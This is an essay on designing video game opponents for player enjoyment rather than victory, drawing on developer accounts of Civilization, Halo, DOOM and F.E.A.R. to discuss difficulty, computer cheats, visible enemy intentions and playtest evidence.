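# Designing Game Opponents for Player Experience Rather Than Winning

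## Why a game opponent should not simply try to win

Most competitive games need an opponent, and when no other person is available, software takes the part. Opponent AI is the software that controls a rival or an enemy in a game. It may be a set of rules that a programmer wrote or a model trained to play. When it fills a place that a person could fill, such as the other side of a chessboard or an empty slot in an online shooter, players call it a bot.

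The best-known game-playing programs, in chess and Go, are designed to win, but AI in commercial games mostly has a different goal. In *What is Game AI?*, the opening chapter of a handbook for game programmers, Dill (2013) writes that game AI's only purpose is to help developers "create a compelling experience for the player". He compares this with a general definition of an intelligent agent as a system that acts to maximize its chances of success. An opponent can do very well by that definition and still drive players away.

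Tuts+'s *Making AI Fun* describes how the first-level AI in *Infected*, a computer board game, proved too hard for beginners. It chose high-scoring moves without considering defence or board position, but new players still lost heavily and lost interest. The developers revised the program several times, and beginners still found it too hard. Finally they removed the AI from that level and had the game make a random move every turn. Some people still lost, but the developers say the change "massively improved" retention, the share of players who come back after a given time. They could then reintroduce the serious AI at higher levels. This is only anecdotal evidence, since they give no figures and retention is not a direct measure of fun.

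In *Intelligent Mistakes*, West (2009) tells a similar story about *Steve Davis World Snooker*, a commercial game he had programmed about twenty years earlier. His AI picked the most valuable ball it could pot and potted it, which was easy because the program had the exact position of every ball. For the easier levels, West added a random error to the angle of the shot. Near the end of the project, the client complained that the AI played too well, which puzzled West.

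Strong players can have the same trouble with stronger programs. Fan Hui, the European Go champion, lost five straight games to Google DeepMind's AlphaGo and compared the experience to playing against a wall (Heaven, 2016, *Cleverness isn't everything for a gaming artificial intelligence*). *Minibal* (2026), a paper on algorithms that aim for close results, argues that an opponent that seems unbeatable discourages people from trying new strategies and from playing again, though its experiments involved no human players.

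### "Good" AI and "fun" AI

Soren Johnson designed and programmed *Civilization IV*, part of a series of strategy games in which each player builds up a nation over thousands of years and competes with other nations, usually run by the computer. In a talk at the 2008 Game Developers Conference, he gave the two aims their usual names, "good" AI and "fun" AI. When he announced the talk, Johnson (2008) described "good" AI as AI that designers think of as the player's opponent, and "fun" AI as AI that they think of as an extension of the game's design. He also promised to discuss whether anybody even wants the AI to win.

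A good AI is judged by whether it wins. Johnson, in *Donkeyspace AI Interview*, gives chess and Go as the pure cases, where nobody asks whether the human enjoyed the match. A fun AI is judged by how it affects the player, and in most design work, he says, "we want the AI to grasp defeat from the jaws of victory".

The goomba, the small creature that walks towards Mario in Nintendo's platform games, is an extreme example of an opponent designed for fun. An essay in Game Developer points out that a goomba has no win state. It is a moving obstacle that makes the player time a jump, and killing Mario more often would not make it better. The guards in a stealth game have far more elaborate decision-making, but according to the essay they also win nothing by catching the player.

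Designers sometimes struggle to explain this to colleagues. In a 2009 e-mail exchange that Johnson published as *AI and Designers Discussion*, Alex Hutchinson, then a creative director at Electronic Arts in Montreal, complained that people confuse AI that will "destroy you" with AI that is "good". Engineers on his action game wanted enemies to use cover properly, never expose themselves and sprint to a new position when the player outflanked them. Hutchinson wanted an outflanked enemy to look shocked and then, more or less, let himself be shot. If the enemy flees and the player misses, the player gets no reward for outflanking him.

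Johnson's *Playing to Lose*, the online version of his talk, places *Civilization* somewhere between the two extremes, and his other writing helps explain why. *AI Fallibility And The Chick Parabola* (Johnson, 2010) separates symmetrical games, where the computer has to play the same game as the human, from asymmetrical ones such as *Super Mario Bros.*, where the enemy is a "speed bump" that designers can tune to the right height. In GamesRadar's *CIVilized conversation with Soren Johnson*, he says that convincing animations and a well-timed smart remark help a lot in asymmetrical games set in a lifelike world. They do little for a rival nation in *Civilization*, which founds cities and raises armies much as the player does and must do so competently to challenge an experienced player.

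That favours good AI, but Johnson's experience with players led him away from it. He wrote in the 2009 exchange that he did not want the computer's nations to play as ruthlessly as a human would, betraying the player whenever it helped them. Players judge the computer's diplomacy and bonuses by standards they do not apply to one another.

The "Chick parabola" of Johnson's title describes how too weak an opponent can make a player lose interest. Tom Chick, a games journalist, described his feelings about the strategy game *Empire: Total War* as a curve. He disliked the game while its rules baffled him and liked it more as he learned them. Then he found out that the AI was terrible, and lost all interest at the point where he thought a game should take off. One problem was that the AI could not coordinate its land and naval forces well enough to invade by sea. A player who knows this can leave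 the coasts undefended, or lure the computer into wasting its resources on hopeless landings. This is an exploit, a weakness that players use to win in a way the designers did not intend. Johnson prefers to fix such problems by changing the game. In *Rise of Nations*, armies that reach the shore turn into boats, so the computer does not have to manage a transport fleet.

An opponent can be too strong or too weak, and the right strength depends on the player and how long they have been playing. The random moves that kept beginners playing *Infected* would presumably have bored them before long.

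### What a program can score

Every opponent has an objective, the result its makers built or trained it to bring about. For a trained opponent, they write the objective as a reward function, a formula that turns events in the game into a number, and training adjusts the model to increase that number. The simplest reward function for winning gives 1 for a win and 0 for anything else. A program can compute it from the game state, the full description of where every piece stands and what the score is, because the rules define a win in those terms. The program can therefore play itself millions of times without a person judging the results. Studios still find winning the easier target. In *Augmenting Game AI with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a paper from Electronic Arts, Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues (2026) call superhuman agents "relatively easy" to train and authentic ones "much harder".

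Enjoyment, fairness and challenge are states of the player, and the game state does not record them. In *Depth and Design*, a talk to AI researchers, the game designer Raph Koster said "My final platform is humans, not silicon" and described fun as a psychological response that designers would like to treat as a quality of the game (Koster, 2018).

Koster's example of the card game Set suggests that challenge, which seems the easiest of the three to calculate, is harder than it looks. Players race to find three cards among twelve that are, in each of four features, either all alike or all different. A computer can check all 220 possible groups of three instantly, so it finds every kind of set equally easy. Koster says that people most readily see cards that share a feature, then a sequence of quantities, and only after that differences of shape and shading. Two layouts that take a program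 the same amount of computation can therefore differ in difficulty for a person.

The *Infected* team had trouble with fairness when they began a multiplayer sequel. Their AI chose the highest-scoring move each turn, which often meant attacking a player who was already weak. The rules allowed this, but players hated being attacked for no reason they could see, so the developers made the AI less likely to attack anyone who was losing or had recently been attacked.

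Experiments suggest that a player's enjoyment sometimes depends on whether they believe their opponent is human. *Game AI Not Fun?* (Ito, 2026) pooled nine studies that compared human with computer opponents. On measures of motivation, emotion and arousal, people responded more strongly to human opponents, by 0.63 standard deviations on average (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.94). Humans may play differently from programs, which could account for some of the gap. But in five of the nine studies a program played both parts, and only the participants' belief about the opponent differed. Two of those five still found clear gaps of about 0.6 standard deviations, while the other three found differences too small to distinguish from zero. A formula that uses only the state of the board could not detect an effect of the player's belief.

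This leaves a designer with two options. One is to constrain the opponent directly, as West did with his random error, and see how players respond. Designers usually do this in a playtest, where people from outside the team play the unfinished game while designers watch and question them. Chess programmers similarly make a program sometimes choose a weaker move or blunder on purpose, according to The Strong National Museum of Play. Such a constraint need not change the opponent's objective. According to a passage on Slashdot, a chess program given less computation is still trying to win, only "crippled", and it makes mistakes that no human would make.

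The other way is to choose a proxy metric, a measurable quantity that stands in for what designers really want. It might be the closeness of the final score, a rating that players give afterwards, or engagement, meaning how much or how long people play. Engagement measures behaviour, and people can play for hours without reporting much enjoyment.

Researchers also have to choose how to measure player experience, and their choice partly determines the result. The twenty studies in Ito's wider review used questionnaires, brain scans, facial muscle activity, heart rate, skin conductance, time spent playing and the decision to play again. In a 2009 experiment by Ravaja, the advantage of human opponents in arousal was 2.5 standard deviations by one facial-muscle measure and 0.6 by skin conductance.

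An invented game shows how an opponent's objective changes its choice of move. Two sides fight over eleven towns, and whoever holds more after the last turn wins. The computer holds six, the player holds five, and two turns remain. The computer can seize the player's undefended harbour, which would cut off the player's army and almost certainly win the game. It can instead abandon a border town without a fight, or march on the player's fortress, a bold attack that may succeed or may leave its own capital undefended. Suppose the studio has simulated the rest of the game many times after each move and has asked playtesters to rate games in which each move occurred.

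| Move | Chance that the computer wins | Average distance from a one-town loss | Playtesters' average rating, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seize the harbour | 98% | 3.0 towns | 2.0 |
| Abandon the border town | 5% | 0.1 towns | 2.7 |
| March on the fortress | 50% | 1.8 towns | 4.3 |

An opponent that aims to win seizes the harbour. One that aims to lose narrowly abandons the border town, and an attentive player may well notice that it let them win. One that aims for a high enjoyment rating marches on the fortress. A simulator can compute the win chances and the distances overnight without human players, but the ratings must come from people and reflect only those people's experience. A beginner who does not spot the open capital sees only an army at the gates, and might rate the same game a 1.

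### Flow

Many designers have borrowed from psychology a general rule for how hard an opponent should be. Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi used the word "flow" for a state of absorbed, enjoyable concentration, and his theory holds that it arises when the challenge of an activity matches the person's skill. Too much challenge causes anxiety and too little causes boredom. Designers often draw this as a chart of challenge against skill, with a diagonal channel between anxiety and boredom. Because players steadily improve with practice, an opponent of fixed strength will be too hard at first, right for a while and then too easy, so only an opponent that grows harder keeps the player in the channel.

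Koster had reached a similar view by thinking about learning. The slides of Koster (2003), *Austin Game Conference 2003 Keynote Theory of Fun*, describe games as puzzles about patterns. Players get frustrated and quit if they can find no pattern in the noise, and get bored once they have mastered the pattern. The fun lies between these two points, on the rising side of Chick's parabola. Koster's account emphasizes what the player still has to learn, so an even score would matter little if the player had already worked out the opponent's every habit.

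The simpler idea, that challenge should match skill, was attractive in practice because a program can use match results to estimate difficulty-skill balance, or how closely a game's difficulty matches the player's ability. If someone wins about half their matches, the two sides are probably well matched. If balance produces enjoyment, then an opponent can aim for enjoyment by aiming for balance, which, unlike enjoyment, can be estimated from the game state. Experimenters have since tested with players whether balance does produce enjoyment.

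## Giving opponents human limits and making their intentions visible

Designers who constrain an opponent directly do not need a formula for balance. A well-documented example is *Halo* (2001), a shooter for Microsoft's Xbox console in which the player is an armoured soldier fighting the Covenant, an alliance of alien species. In *The Illusion of Intelligence*, a 2002 talk to other developers, Butcher and Griesemer explained how the studio Bungie had designed the aliens. The player could fool them and frighten some of them into running away, although Butcher and Griesemer listed "omniscient and relentless enemies" as one way to provide the challenge that players expect.

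### What an enemy could know and do

Players assume that an enemy's abilities resemble their own, so Bungie tried to make that roughly true. An enemy should see and know only what the player could in its place. No enemy had perfect aim. The Elites, tall warriors who lead the Covenant's squads, had shields that recharged exactly as the player's did. Some enemies could turn invisible, but the player got to try invisibility too. The team allowed exceptions if players could easily recognize the extra ability and predict its limits. For example, the Flood, another alien species, could run faster and jump higher than the player.

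A game's program has the position of everything in the game, as West's snooker program had the position of every ball. Bungie therefore had to keep most of that information from the enemies, letting each one receive it only through simulated senses. Butcher and Griesemer list vision, hearing, touch and "ESP" under the words "no cheating", but their slides don't explain "ESP".

Each enemy kept its own record of what its senses picked up and based its decisions on that record. The team considered giving every enemy a complete model of the world but dropped the idea. Instead, an enemy remembered only nearby objects and a few crucial ones, and its record could be out of date. If a player slipped away unseen, the enemy could keep watching a rock the player had already left.

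Changes in the record produced events, such as spotting the player, coming under fire or seeing a companion die. Depending on its species, a character could respond to an event by charging, fleeing, taking cover, throwing a grenade, climbing into a vehicle or going to check a body. Grunts, the small and cowardly foot soldiers, fled easily. Elites took cover when hurt and charged wildly when badly hurt. The game did all this for 20 to 25 characters at a time, using about 15% of the Xbox's processing power.

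### Why Bungie discarded hidden states

Bungie dropped hidden states, including a system of graded emotions. A hidden state is an internal variable, such as a mood, that changes what an enemy does without any outward sign. If players could not see why an enemy had acted, they would think the action less intelligent and find it harder to learn from it or predict the enemy's next action.

The enemies showed their decisions through speech, posture and gesture. A sneaking alien moved differently from one that was hiding or running, and decisions had their own animations and lines of dialogue. When an animation could not show what an enemy had decided, it could at least show that the enemy had made a decision. The game had 5,147 recorded lines for 12 speaking characters. Hundreds of events a second could trigger a line, so the program chose among them by priority, context, relevance and whether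 the line would be a repeat.

Bungie also discarded randomness. An enemy that chose at random between charging and hiding would surprise players, but they could learn little from it. In *Halo*, the same cause tended to produce the same kind of reaction, and the variety came from the player, whose position and timing were always slightly different.

Damian Isla, who worked on the sequel, wrote in *GDC 2005 Proceeding* (Isla, 2005) that an untrained observer should be able to guess an enemy's internal state and to explain and predict its actions. He wanted players to be able to tell themselves a story about a fight, such as that a Grunt ran because the player had drawn a sword, then turned to fight because the player had cornered it.

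Players also credited enemies with intentions that no one had programmed. They assumed that a squad near an important switch was guarding it, until the squad did something that showed otherwise. Bungie mostly faked such intentions. Designers gave each group an area to hold and a condition, such as a number of casualties, that made it fall back to a smaller area. About 80% of the game's fights needed nothing more complicated.

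### The playtests

Bungie usually tested on groups of 25 to 35 people who were not keen gamers and had never played *Halo*. They played for an hour in a lab while the designers watched, then filled in a survey. In one early session, more than half the players asked if they could stop and go home.

Butcher and Griesemer give the survey results from a playtest with weak enemies and another with tougher ones.

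| Answer | Weak enemies | Tough enemies |
|---|---|---|
| Very intelligent | 8% | 43% |
| Somewhat intelligent | 72% | 57% |
| Not intelligent | 20% | 0% |
| Too easy | 36% | 0% |
| About right | 52% | 92% |
| Too hard | 12% | 7% |

These percentages fit groups of 25 and about 28 people. If those were the sizes, two people in the first group and twelve in the second called the enemies very intelligent. Chance would produce a gap that large only about once in 200 tries, so toughness probably changed people's answers, provided that the two groups were alike and nothing else about the game had changed. The size of the effect is much less certain, because twelve people out of 28 is compatible with a true share anywhere from about a quarter to three-fifths. The share answering "too hard" fell even though the enemies had become tougher, but that fall amounts to one person.

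The talk summed up the lesson as "Smarter = Tougher" and "Tougher = Smarter". One explanation is that an enemy that dies at the first shot has no time to take cover or retreat, so players never see it do anything clever. A developer's post on Game Developer makes this argument about *Halo*'s difficulty settings. Enemies on Legendary, the hardest setting, have more health and live longer, so they get through more of their behaviours. But Bungie found that players assumed easy enemies were stupid, which could have raised the tougher enemies' scores even if they had done nothing new. A studio could separate the two explanations by giving enemies more health and weaker weapons, so that they lived longer without making the game harder.

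Under either explanation, a studio can make enemies seem more intelligent without improving their decisions. Bungie also adjusted weapon ranges to keep players at a middle distance, because enemies looked oblivious when players sniped at them from far away and robotic when players fought them up close.

Nearly all of the second group thought the difficulty was about right, so the change seems to have suited players as well. However, this does not measure how much they enjoyed the game. Boutros (2008), in *GDMag Q&A*, interviewed Francois Boucher-Genesse, a designer on *Halo 3*, who found that playtesters sometimes gave the highest ratings for fun to the places where most of them died. One was a battle with an enemy machine called a Scarab, and Boucher-Genesse could hardly believe its ratings after seeing how often the Scarab killed players.

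### A pause that looked like a bug

Early versions of *Halo*'s enemies paused briefly between seeing players and recognizing them as an enemy. The pause let players shoot first or retreat from a fight they couldn't handle. It also reflected a human limit, since people generally take 0.2 to 0.4 seconds to react, according to *You had me at 'AAAAHHH'* (Ocio Barriales, 2020), a guide to enemy reactions by a game AI developer. But playtesters said the pause made the AI look dumb, so Bungie removed it from every character.

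The pause may have failed because players could not tell whether an enemy that showed no reaction was hesitating or had noticed nothing. Ocio Barriales warns that players interpret a missing reaction as broken AI. He still recommends short delays of varying length, because enemies that all react at the same instant look robotic. He also wants enemies to look surprised when the player turns up somewhere unexpected, so that the player sees a reaction during the delay and can enjoy having outwitted them.

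Bungie may later have brought the pause back for Jackal snipers, bird-like aliens introduced in *Halo 2*. On its Legendary difficulty, they shot very quickly and killed with a single hit, according to Halopedia, a fan encyclopedia. Gfinity Esports' *The Silent Killer* adds that players usually discovered a sniper by being shot. Wu's fan-site post *Teaming Up with Halo's AI* (2007) says that *Halo 3* restored the pause for these snipers and that the fights became far more enjoyable.

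The developers' accounts make this plausible but don't confirm it. Microsoft's *AI Parameters Modified by Difficulty* lists a "new target delay" that varies with difficulty among the enemy settings in *Halo 3*, but no special delay for snipers. When Boutros asked what had made Legendary popular again, Boucher-Genesse credited more time for polishing and more feedback from players, and did not mention a pause. He did say that players who die on Legendary must feel they could have avoided it. Players won't feel that way if an unseen sniper kills them with the first shot, and a delay before the shot would help. The same delay in an ordinary alien standing in plain view would help the player less and look worse.

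### A panic that players missed

Grunts run away when an Elite dies, so a player who works this out can scatter a squad by killing its leader first. According to Isla, if a leader dies in *Halo 2* and no other leader is nearby, the program adds fleeing to a Grunt's list of possible behaviours for a second or two. The Grunt then flees unless a behaviour higher on the list takes precedence, such as getting into the player's vehicle.

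Nobody initially noticed the rule in the first game's playtests. Bungie kept adding clues until every Grunt ran away screaming and waving its arms whenever an Elite died, and half the time one of them shouted "Leader Dead, Run Away!" The developers, who had watched many playtests, still guessed that less than a third of players made the connection. Pinchbeck, a games scholar, describes this as players failing to read an intentional cue, and argues that the Grunts' actual intelligence hardly matters by comparison.

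In a later interview reported by Game Developer, Isla said that players cannot keep track of small details in a frantic firefight, so the team had to overplay the enemies' behaviour. The Halo series kept this approach. Windows Central's *Halo Infinite's enemy AI are absolutely delightful* describes Grunts who first insult the player, then usually flee and beg for their lives once their commander is dead.

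### Limiting how many enemies attack at once

Even if each enemy is fair, a group of them can overwhelm a player by attacking together. Many action games therefore make enemies take turns. Signals and Light's *What IS an enemy attack?*, an essay by a designer of such games, explains the usual method, which many developers call attack tickets. The player has a fixed number of tickets, which enemies must reserve to attack. An enemy can begin an attack only if enough tickets are free, and it releases them when it finishes or something interrupts it. With five tickets, five enemies can each make a one-ticket attack, or a single enemy can make a five-ticket attack. The others wait or change position, and keep checking whether they can attack. Some games require more tickets for an attack from behind, which the player cannot see coming.

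The role-playing game *Kingdoms of Amalur: Reckoning* limited how enemies could crowd and attack the player. Unity 2018 Artificial Intelligence Cookbook's *Building a fighting circle* credits the game's developers with the method, known as the Kung-Fu Circle. The method places an imaginary ring of positions around the player. Each creature has a weight that counts towards the ring's capacity, so one huge creature takes up the room of several small ones. Each attack also has a weight, which counts towards a separate limit.

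Thompson's *Cyber Demons* describes a similar system in *DOOM* (2016), a shooter about fighting demons, based on talks by its developers at id Software and conversations with unnamed sources. The game has a separate supply of tokens for each type of attack, such as close-range or long-range, and the supply depends on the difficulty setting. A demon requests a token before it attacks and returns it afterwards. No demon can start a new attack during a "glory kill", a finishing move that the player cannot interrupt to defend themselves.

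Enemies that wait their turn in front of the player can look as stupid as *Halo*'s pausing aliens did. *DOOM* deals with this by letting a demon in the player's view steal a token from one that is less well placed, so the player sees it attack instead of standing idle.

Designers differ in how much pressure they want a crowd of enemies to create. Tuts+'s *Battle Circle AI* contrasts *Batman: Arkham Asylum*, where enemies wait patiently and give plenty of warning, with *Dark Souls*, where they keep out of one another's way but will still mob the player, which discourages players from getting surrounded at all.

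Players rarely notice these rules separately, so the rules are hard to judge. Signals and Light, written by a game designer, says that in complicated games even the developers need special displays to see why an enemy attacked when it did. Players may have a bad time because of how a studio limited its enemies, yet be unable to say what was wrong.

### Missing on purpose

Studios can also make attackers less accurate without changing their number. Ocio Barriales's *Using Your Combat AI Accuracy to Balance Difficulty* explains that damage can spike unexpectedly when several enemies shoot at once. Suppose that five enemies each fire once a second, each shot has a 50% chance of hitting, and five hits kill. About once every 32 seconds, all five will hit in the same second and kill a player at full health without warning. At a 25% chance of hitting, the average damage halves, but these sudden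 deaths become 32 times rarer, happening about once every 17 minutes.

A fixed error like the one West added to his snooker shots would lower accuracy throughout a fight. In *Halo 3*, according to Microsoft, enemies' fire instead starts out inaccurate and becomes accurate at a speed that depends on the difficulty setting. The first shots are therefore the most likely to miss, and players can learn from them that someone is shooting at them, and roughly from where, while they still have time to react.

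In *DOOM*, demons deliberately miss a player who is running at top speed and hit more often as the player slows down. On higher difficulty settings, their aim adjusts to movement faster. The developers wanted players to charge at demons rather than hide from them, and this rule encourages them to do so by making it the safest way to play. For the same reason, demons do not shoot at explosive barrels, even when the player is standing beside one, which leaves the barrels for the player to use against them. They also seek out open positions near cover, where the player can see them. Thompson says id built this positioning behavior by reversing a system from an earlier game, *Rage*, that had sent enemies to hide.

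### Enemies that announce their plans

In *F.E.A.R.* (2005), a shooter by Monolith Productions, players fight squads of soldiers who talk constantly. Jeff Orkin, who worked on the game's AI, thought coordination between enemies was wasted effort if players could not see it. *Three States and a Plan* (Orkin, 2006) explains that a coordinating program regularly groups nearby soldiers into squads and can give a squad a joint task, such as having one soldier keep firing at the player while the others move to cover. The program chooses the soldiers' lines to match their actions, after it has decided what they will do.

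Where possible, the lines form a conversation. When a soldier is wounded, a comrade asks how he is, and he answers. Monolith also used speech to explain why a soldier was doing nothing, whereas the pause in *Halo* went unexplained. If a soldier under fire stays where he is because he has no better position, he shouts "I've got nowhere to go!", and the player is less likely to think he is stupid.

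Some of the soldiers' lines refer to actions that the game does not support. The last survivor of a squad calls for reinforcements, but Monolith never built a way to send any. Players soon meet more soldiers as they move through the level and assume he called them. Monolith did not program squads to flank the player either. If a soldier's only free cover is on the far side of a wall, he may take a back route to it and come out beside the player, which looks like deliberate flanking.

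Players can use a panicking Grunt's shout because it reflects a real rule about leaders. The soldiers' call for reinforcements makes them seem more intelligent but doesn't help players in this way, because killing the soldier before he calls would not change who comes next. Both signal intent, and players asked in a survey how intelligent the enemies seem could give equal credit for each.

The evidence that the talking worked comes mostly from what players wrote. One forum poster marvelled that the soldiers give each other orders and "actually DO what they're told!" Orkin writes in a later chapter, *Combat Dialogue in FEAR*, that reviews and forum discussions made it obvious that squad behaviour was what stood out to players. His rule was "If the AI didn't say it, it didn't happen." People who post about a game are not a random sample of its players, so their comments show that some players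 noticed the coordination but not how many did.

Speech can also reveal that an opponent is a program. Orkin's team attached lines to the code by hand and needed much trial and error to stop soldiers from asking for the status of a comrade whose limbs an explosion had just blown off. Repetition is a problem even when a line is accurate. Ocio Barriales imagines a guard who shouts that the player is "by the well". The first time, players are impressed that he has noticed the well. If they hide, return to the same spot and hear the line again, they soon get annoyed. Ocio Barriales suggests making the program wait before it reuses a striking line and having the guard shout something less memorable in the meantime, such as "over there".

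## Which computer advantages players accept and which they call cheating

Bungie had to keep information from *Halo*'s enemies to make them fair. Strategy game designers usually have the opposite problem, because a computer-run nation in *Civilization* faces the same decisions as the player but handles them less well. Designers often compensate with cheats, which are advantages that the rules give the computer but not the player. Players tolerate some cheats and hate others. They also accuse computer rivals of cheating for moves they would happily make themselves.

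### Why computer rivals need help

Gomme's (2023) doctoral thesis, *Player Expectations of Strategy Game AI*, lists what makes strategy games hard for a program to play. The maps are full of information, some of it hidden, and each side has a huge number of possible moves, which the program has little time to choose among. Testing changes is also slow for studios because a full game can take hours. Johnson adds that AI is notoriously bad at judging trust and betrayal, making long-term investments, fighting on several fronts and avoiding traps that any person would see. In a turn-based game such as *Civilization*, players can also take as long as they like to find the best move.

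A player's report on *Old World*, Johnson's later strategy game about the ancient world, shows how much the computer can depend on a head start. According to Tobold's Blog (2022), the computer's nations start with two or three cities, while the player starts with one settler and no cities. On one type of map, nobody had much room to expand, and all the nations ended up with a similar number of cities. By then "the AI had already lost", the blogger writes, because it could not use its cities as well as a player could.

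Johnson warns that cheating will not make up for a part of the game that the AI cannot use. For example, extra soldiers would have been little help to the AI in *Empire: Total War* because it could not manage an invasion by sea.

### Small discounts and sudden gifts

In Game Developer's *GD Column 7* (2009), Johnson compares several things that computer nations did in the *Civilization* games and how players took them.

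| What the computer nations did | Could a human player do it? | Players' reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Paid less for units, buildings and technologies | No | Little complaint |
| Received free units in unseen parts of the map | No | Resentment |
| Received a finished Wonder instantly | No | Resentment |
| Declared war on a player who was leading by 1900 AD | Yes | Resentment |
| Sold technologies to one another for whatever the buyer could pay | Yes | Resentment |

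The discounts grow with the difficulty level, and at the lowest levels the computer gets a penalty instead. Johnson says the discounts "have never earned much ire". Their effect on any one turn is too small to notice, and players who look into the details usually understand why the computer needs them.

The free units in the original *Civilization* appeared under the fog of war, which covers the parts of the map that the player's units cannot see. They made it obvious that the computer was playing by different rules. Only one nation can complete each Wonder, a great building such as the Pyramids, so a player can lose many turns of work if a rival finishes first. Players accepted losing this race to a rival that had a steady discount, but not to one that was simply given the Wonder.

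Johnson attributes such reactions to the "inconsistencies and irrationality of human psychology". A discount also differs from a gift in practice, because players can plan around it. Suppose a Wonder requires 300 units of production and both sides produce 10 a turn. A rival with a 20% discount finishes in 24 turns, while the player needs 30. A player who starts seven turns earlier will still win, and one who loses can learn to start earlier next time. If the rival can receive the Wonder on any turn, a player who loses can't tell how much earlier to start.

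A discount can also be so big that players notice it. In *Soren Johnson's Blog*, a discussion on the fan forum CivFanatics, one player complained about Deity, the hardest level of *Civilization IV*. The player could choose a leader suited to building, settle next to stone, research masonry immediately and still lose the Great Wall to a computer nation just before the barbarians arrived. Johnson says players accept this kind of slow race for a Wonder, but this player felt that some games on Deity were impossible to win.

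Gomme found similar complaints in 219 forum comments about the AI in the strategy games *Civilization VI* and *Endless Space 2*. One player called the computer's bonuses "insane", citing its faster production and free starting units. Gomme concludes that players expect a rival in the same role to follow the same rules, and that they would prefer an AI that did not cheat even if the result were the same. The comments came from discussions of the AI's behaviour, where annoyed players are probably over-represented, so the sample doesn't show how many players share these complaints.

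Johnson tried to avoid such complaints in *Old World*. In a 2022 talk, published on Designer Notes as *My Elephant in the Room, Part 3*, he explains that its computer nations get no discounts but start with more cities than the player, how many more depending on the difficulty level. This suits the story, in which the player leads a new people among old empires, and Johnson thought players would enjoy knowing that the AI followed the same rules. At least one player, who writes Tobold's Blog, saw little difference. After using console commands to reveal the map and finding the extra cities, the blogger remarked, without meaning it as a criticism, that the AI in *Civilization* "cheats just as much".

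### When computer nations acted like people

In the original *Civilization*, the computer nations declared war on a human player who was in the lead by 1900 AD. Players felt that the AI was ganging up on them, although Johnson says that most of them would have attacked a leader in a multiplayer game "without a second thought". Their complaint was still reasonable, because a person would attack whoever was winning, whereas Johnson describes a rule aimed at the human. By *Civilization III*, his team had made sure that the AI ignored whether a human or a computer controlled another nation.

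Players still complained. *Civilization III* also introduced a bargaining table, where nations could exchange almost anything, including technologies. A nation keeps any technology it sells and loses nothing directly, so it makes sense to charge a rich nation the full price and accept a few coins from a poor one. Human players learned to do this, and Johnson's team programmed the computer nations to do it too.

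If six computer nations each spend ten turns discovering a different technology and then trade, each has six technologies for ten turns' work, while a player who stayed out of the trading has one. Each nation was acting only in its own interest, but players saw that their rivals were always at about the same level and concluded that they had formed a cartel against the human.

Johnson wrote in 2009 that for *Civilization IV* "we intentionally crippled the AI's ability to trade" with other AI nations. He later explained more precisely on his website, Designer Notes, that computer leaders refused to trade technologies with anyone they did not like enough or anyone who was in the lead. These rules applied equally to humans and computers, and Johnson says they prevented the worst excesses. Refusing to trade with whoever is ahead is a mild way of ganging up, but much less dramatic than declaring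 war.

Designers can also make computer nations too reluctant to trade. One player in Gomme's sample complained that an ally wanted technologies worth ten times the one it offered. Another said rivals hardly ever sold a resource, even when they had more than enough of it.

In his 2022 talk, Johnson concluded that players do not really want AI rivals to behave like humans. When a person is about to win a multiplayer game, the others usually gang up to stop them, even if they were friends before. If computer nations do this, players accuse the AI of not letting them "win fair and square". PC Gamer's *Soren Johnson says Civ 3's bargaining table was a 'big mistake'* (2022), a report on the talk, adds that such a move can seem out of character. Players want a leader to act as that leader would in the story, even if another move would be better.

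Johnson explained the double standard in an interview he reposted on Designer Notes. Players may be annoyed when another person betrays them, but they realize they might have done the same. "Nobody, however, puts themselves into the shoes of an AI," he said. This is a designer's impression from two decades of complaints. A researcher could test it by having the same program betray every participant on the same turn and telling half of them that their opponent was a person.

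Players may also dislike these rivals because the rivals beat them. *Civilization* creator Sid Meier spoke about a "Winner Paradox" in his keynote at the 2010 Game Developers Conference. According to Game Developer's *GDC*, he meant that players want a challenge but also expect to win. A player facing seven equally skilled and determined rivals would win about one game in eight, or once every 160 hours of play if each game lasts 20 hours.

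### The case for rivals that play to win

In *Civilization V* (2010), a computer leader could be the player's ally until near the end of the game, then betray them to win. Shafer (2013), the game's lead designer, explains in *Revisiting the Design of Civ 5* that he wanted the leaders to act human. Players argued for years about whether these betrayals were an improvement.

Its defenders pointed out that only one nation can win under the rules. In the CivFanatics discussion *Jon Shafer on Civ5*, one player wrote that if the game ends when an ally launches a spaceship, betraying that ally is "a question of when". The player thought only a game with several winners could change this. Another, in *Diplomacy is still broken?*, liked that nations could cooperate for a while and still try to win, for example by forming a coalition against a nation that was pulling far ahead.

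One player in the *Soren Johnson's Blog* discussion argued that Johnson's "fun" AI had made *Civilization IV* less fair. Some of its leaders expand and fight hard, but others settle little land, build few soldiers or submit voluntarily to a stronger neighbour. An ambitious leader who starts among weak ones can therefore take them over. The player described a typical game with seven nations, in which one leader holds 20% of the world's land before going to war. By the time the player can intervene, that leader and its subject nations hold more than 40%, while the player has 14% at best. The player argued that the leaders' starting positions had decided the game "at turn 0", since the same person could win easily on the same settings with different neighbours.

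The player had some evidence for this from several games that someone else had posted. In these games, the human was hidden in a part of the world that the computer nations never found, and the computer nations played on until one won. The player said they had correctly guessed the winner each time. These were only a few games, but they suggest that passive rivals can let whichever rival is trying to win do so, as well as making the game gentler. The player wanted all the computer nations to try to win in different ways, with reasonable bonuses, and to form temporary alliances when that improved their chances.

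Others in the discussion enjoyed what this player hated. One said uneven neighbours gave the leaders character, and that a map with at least 30 nations always had some strong ones. Another said luck had kept them playing *Civilization IV* for years.

Critics of *Civilization V* felt that its rivals made friendship pointless. On the same forum, snapple232 complained that the game had hidden the leaders' attitudes, which mattered less if every leader would betray an ally to win. Leaders a player can predict and manipulate may be less human, snapple232 wrote, but they bring politics into the game. Playing alone then offers something a multiplayer match does not. In the *Diplomacy is still broken?* discussion, a player described crushing an army that had invaded a friend's territory. The friend then liked the player less because the player had become more powerful.

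Shafer came to agree with much of this. Because the leaders responded only to the state of the game, they seemed random and had little personality. "They were all crazy, and in the exact same way." After release, he made them more predictable. For his next game, *At the Gates*, he planned to show players a relations score with clear effects. A leader at −5 would never trade with the player, while one at +10 would always help in a war if asked.

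This does not settle whether rivals should play to win, because *Civilization V* changed too much at once. It made leaders more ruthless, but it also hid their attitudes and added a lot of randomness. Bungie had already found that players learn little from an enemy whose reasons they cannot see. The game's AI was also weak. Even the player who wanted competitive rivals said that some of the leaders' actions did not help those leaders win and that the diplomacy was opaque. A fairer test would use a leader who openly warns the player that their alliance will end if the player gets close to victory.

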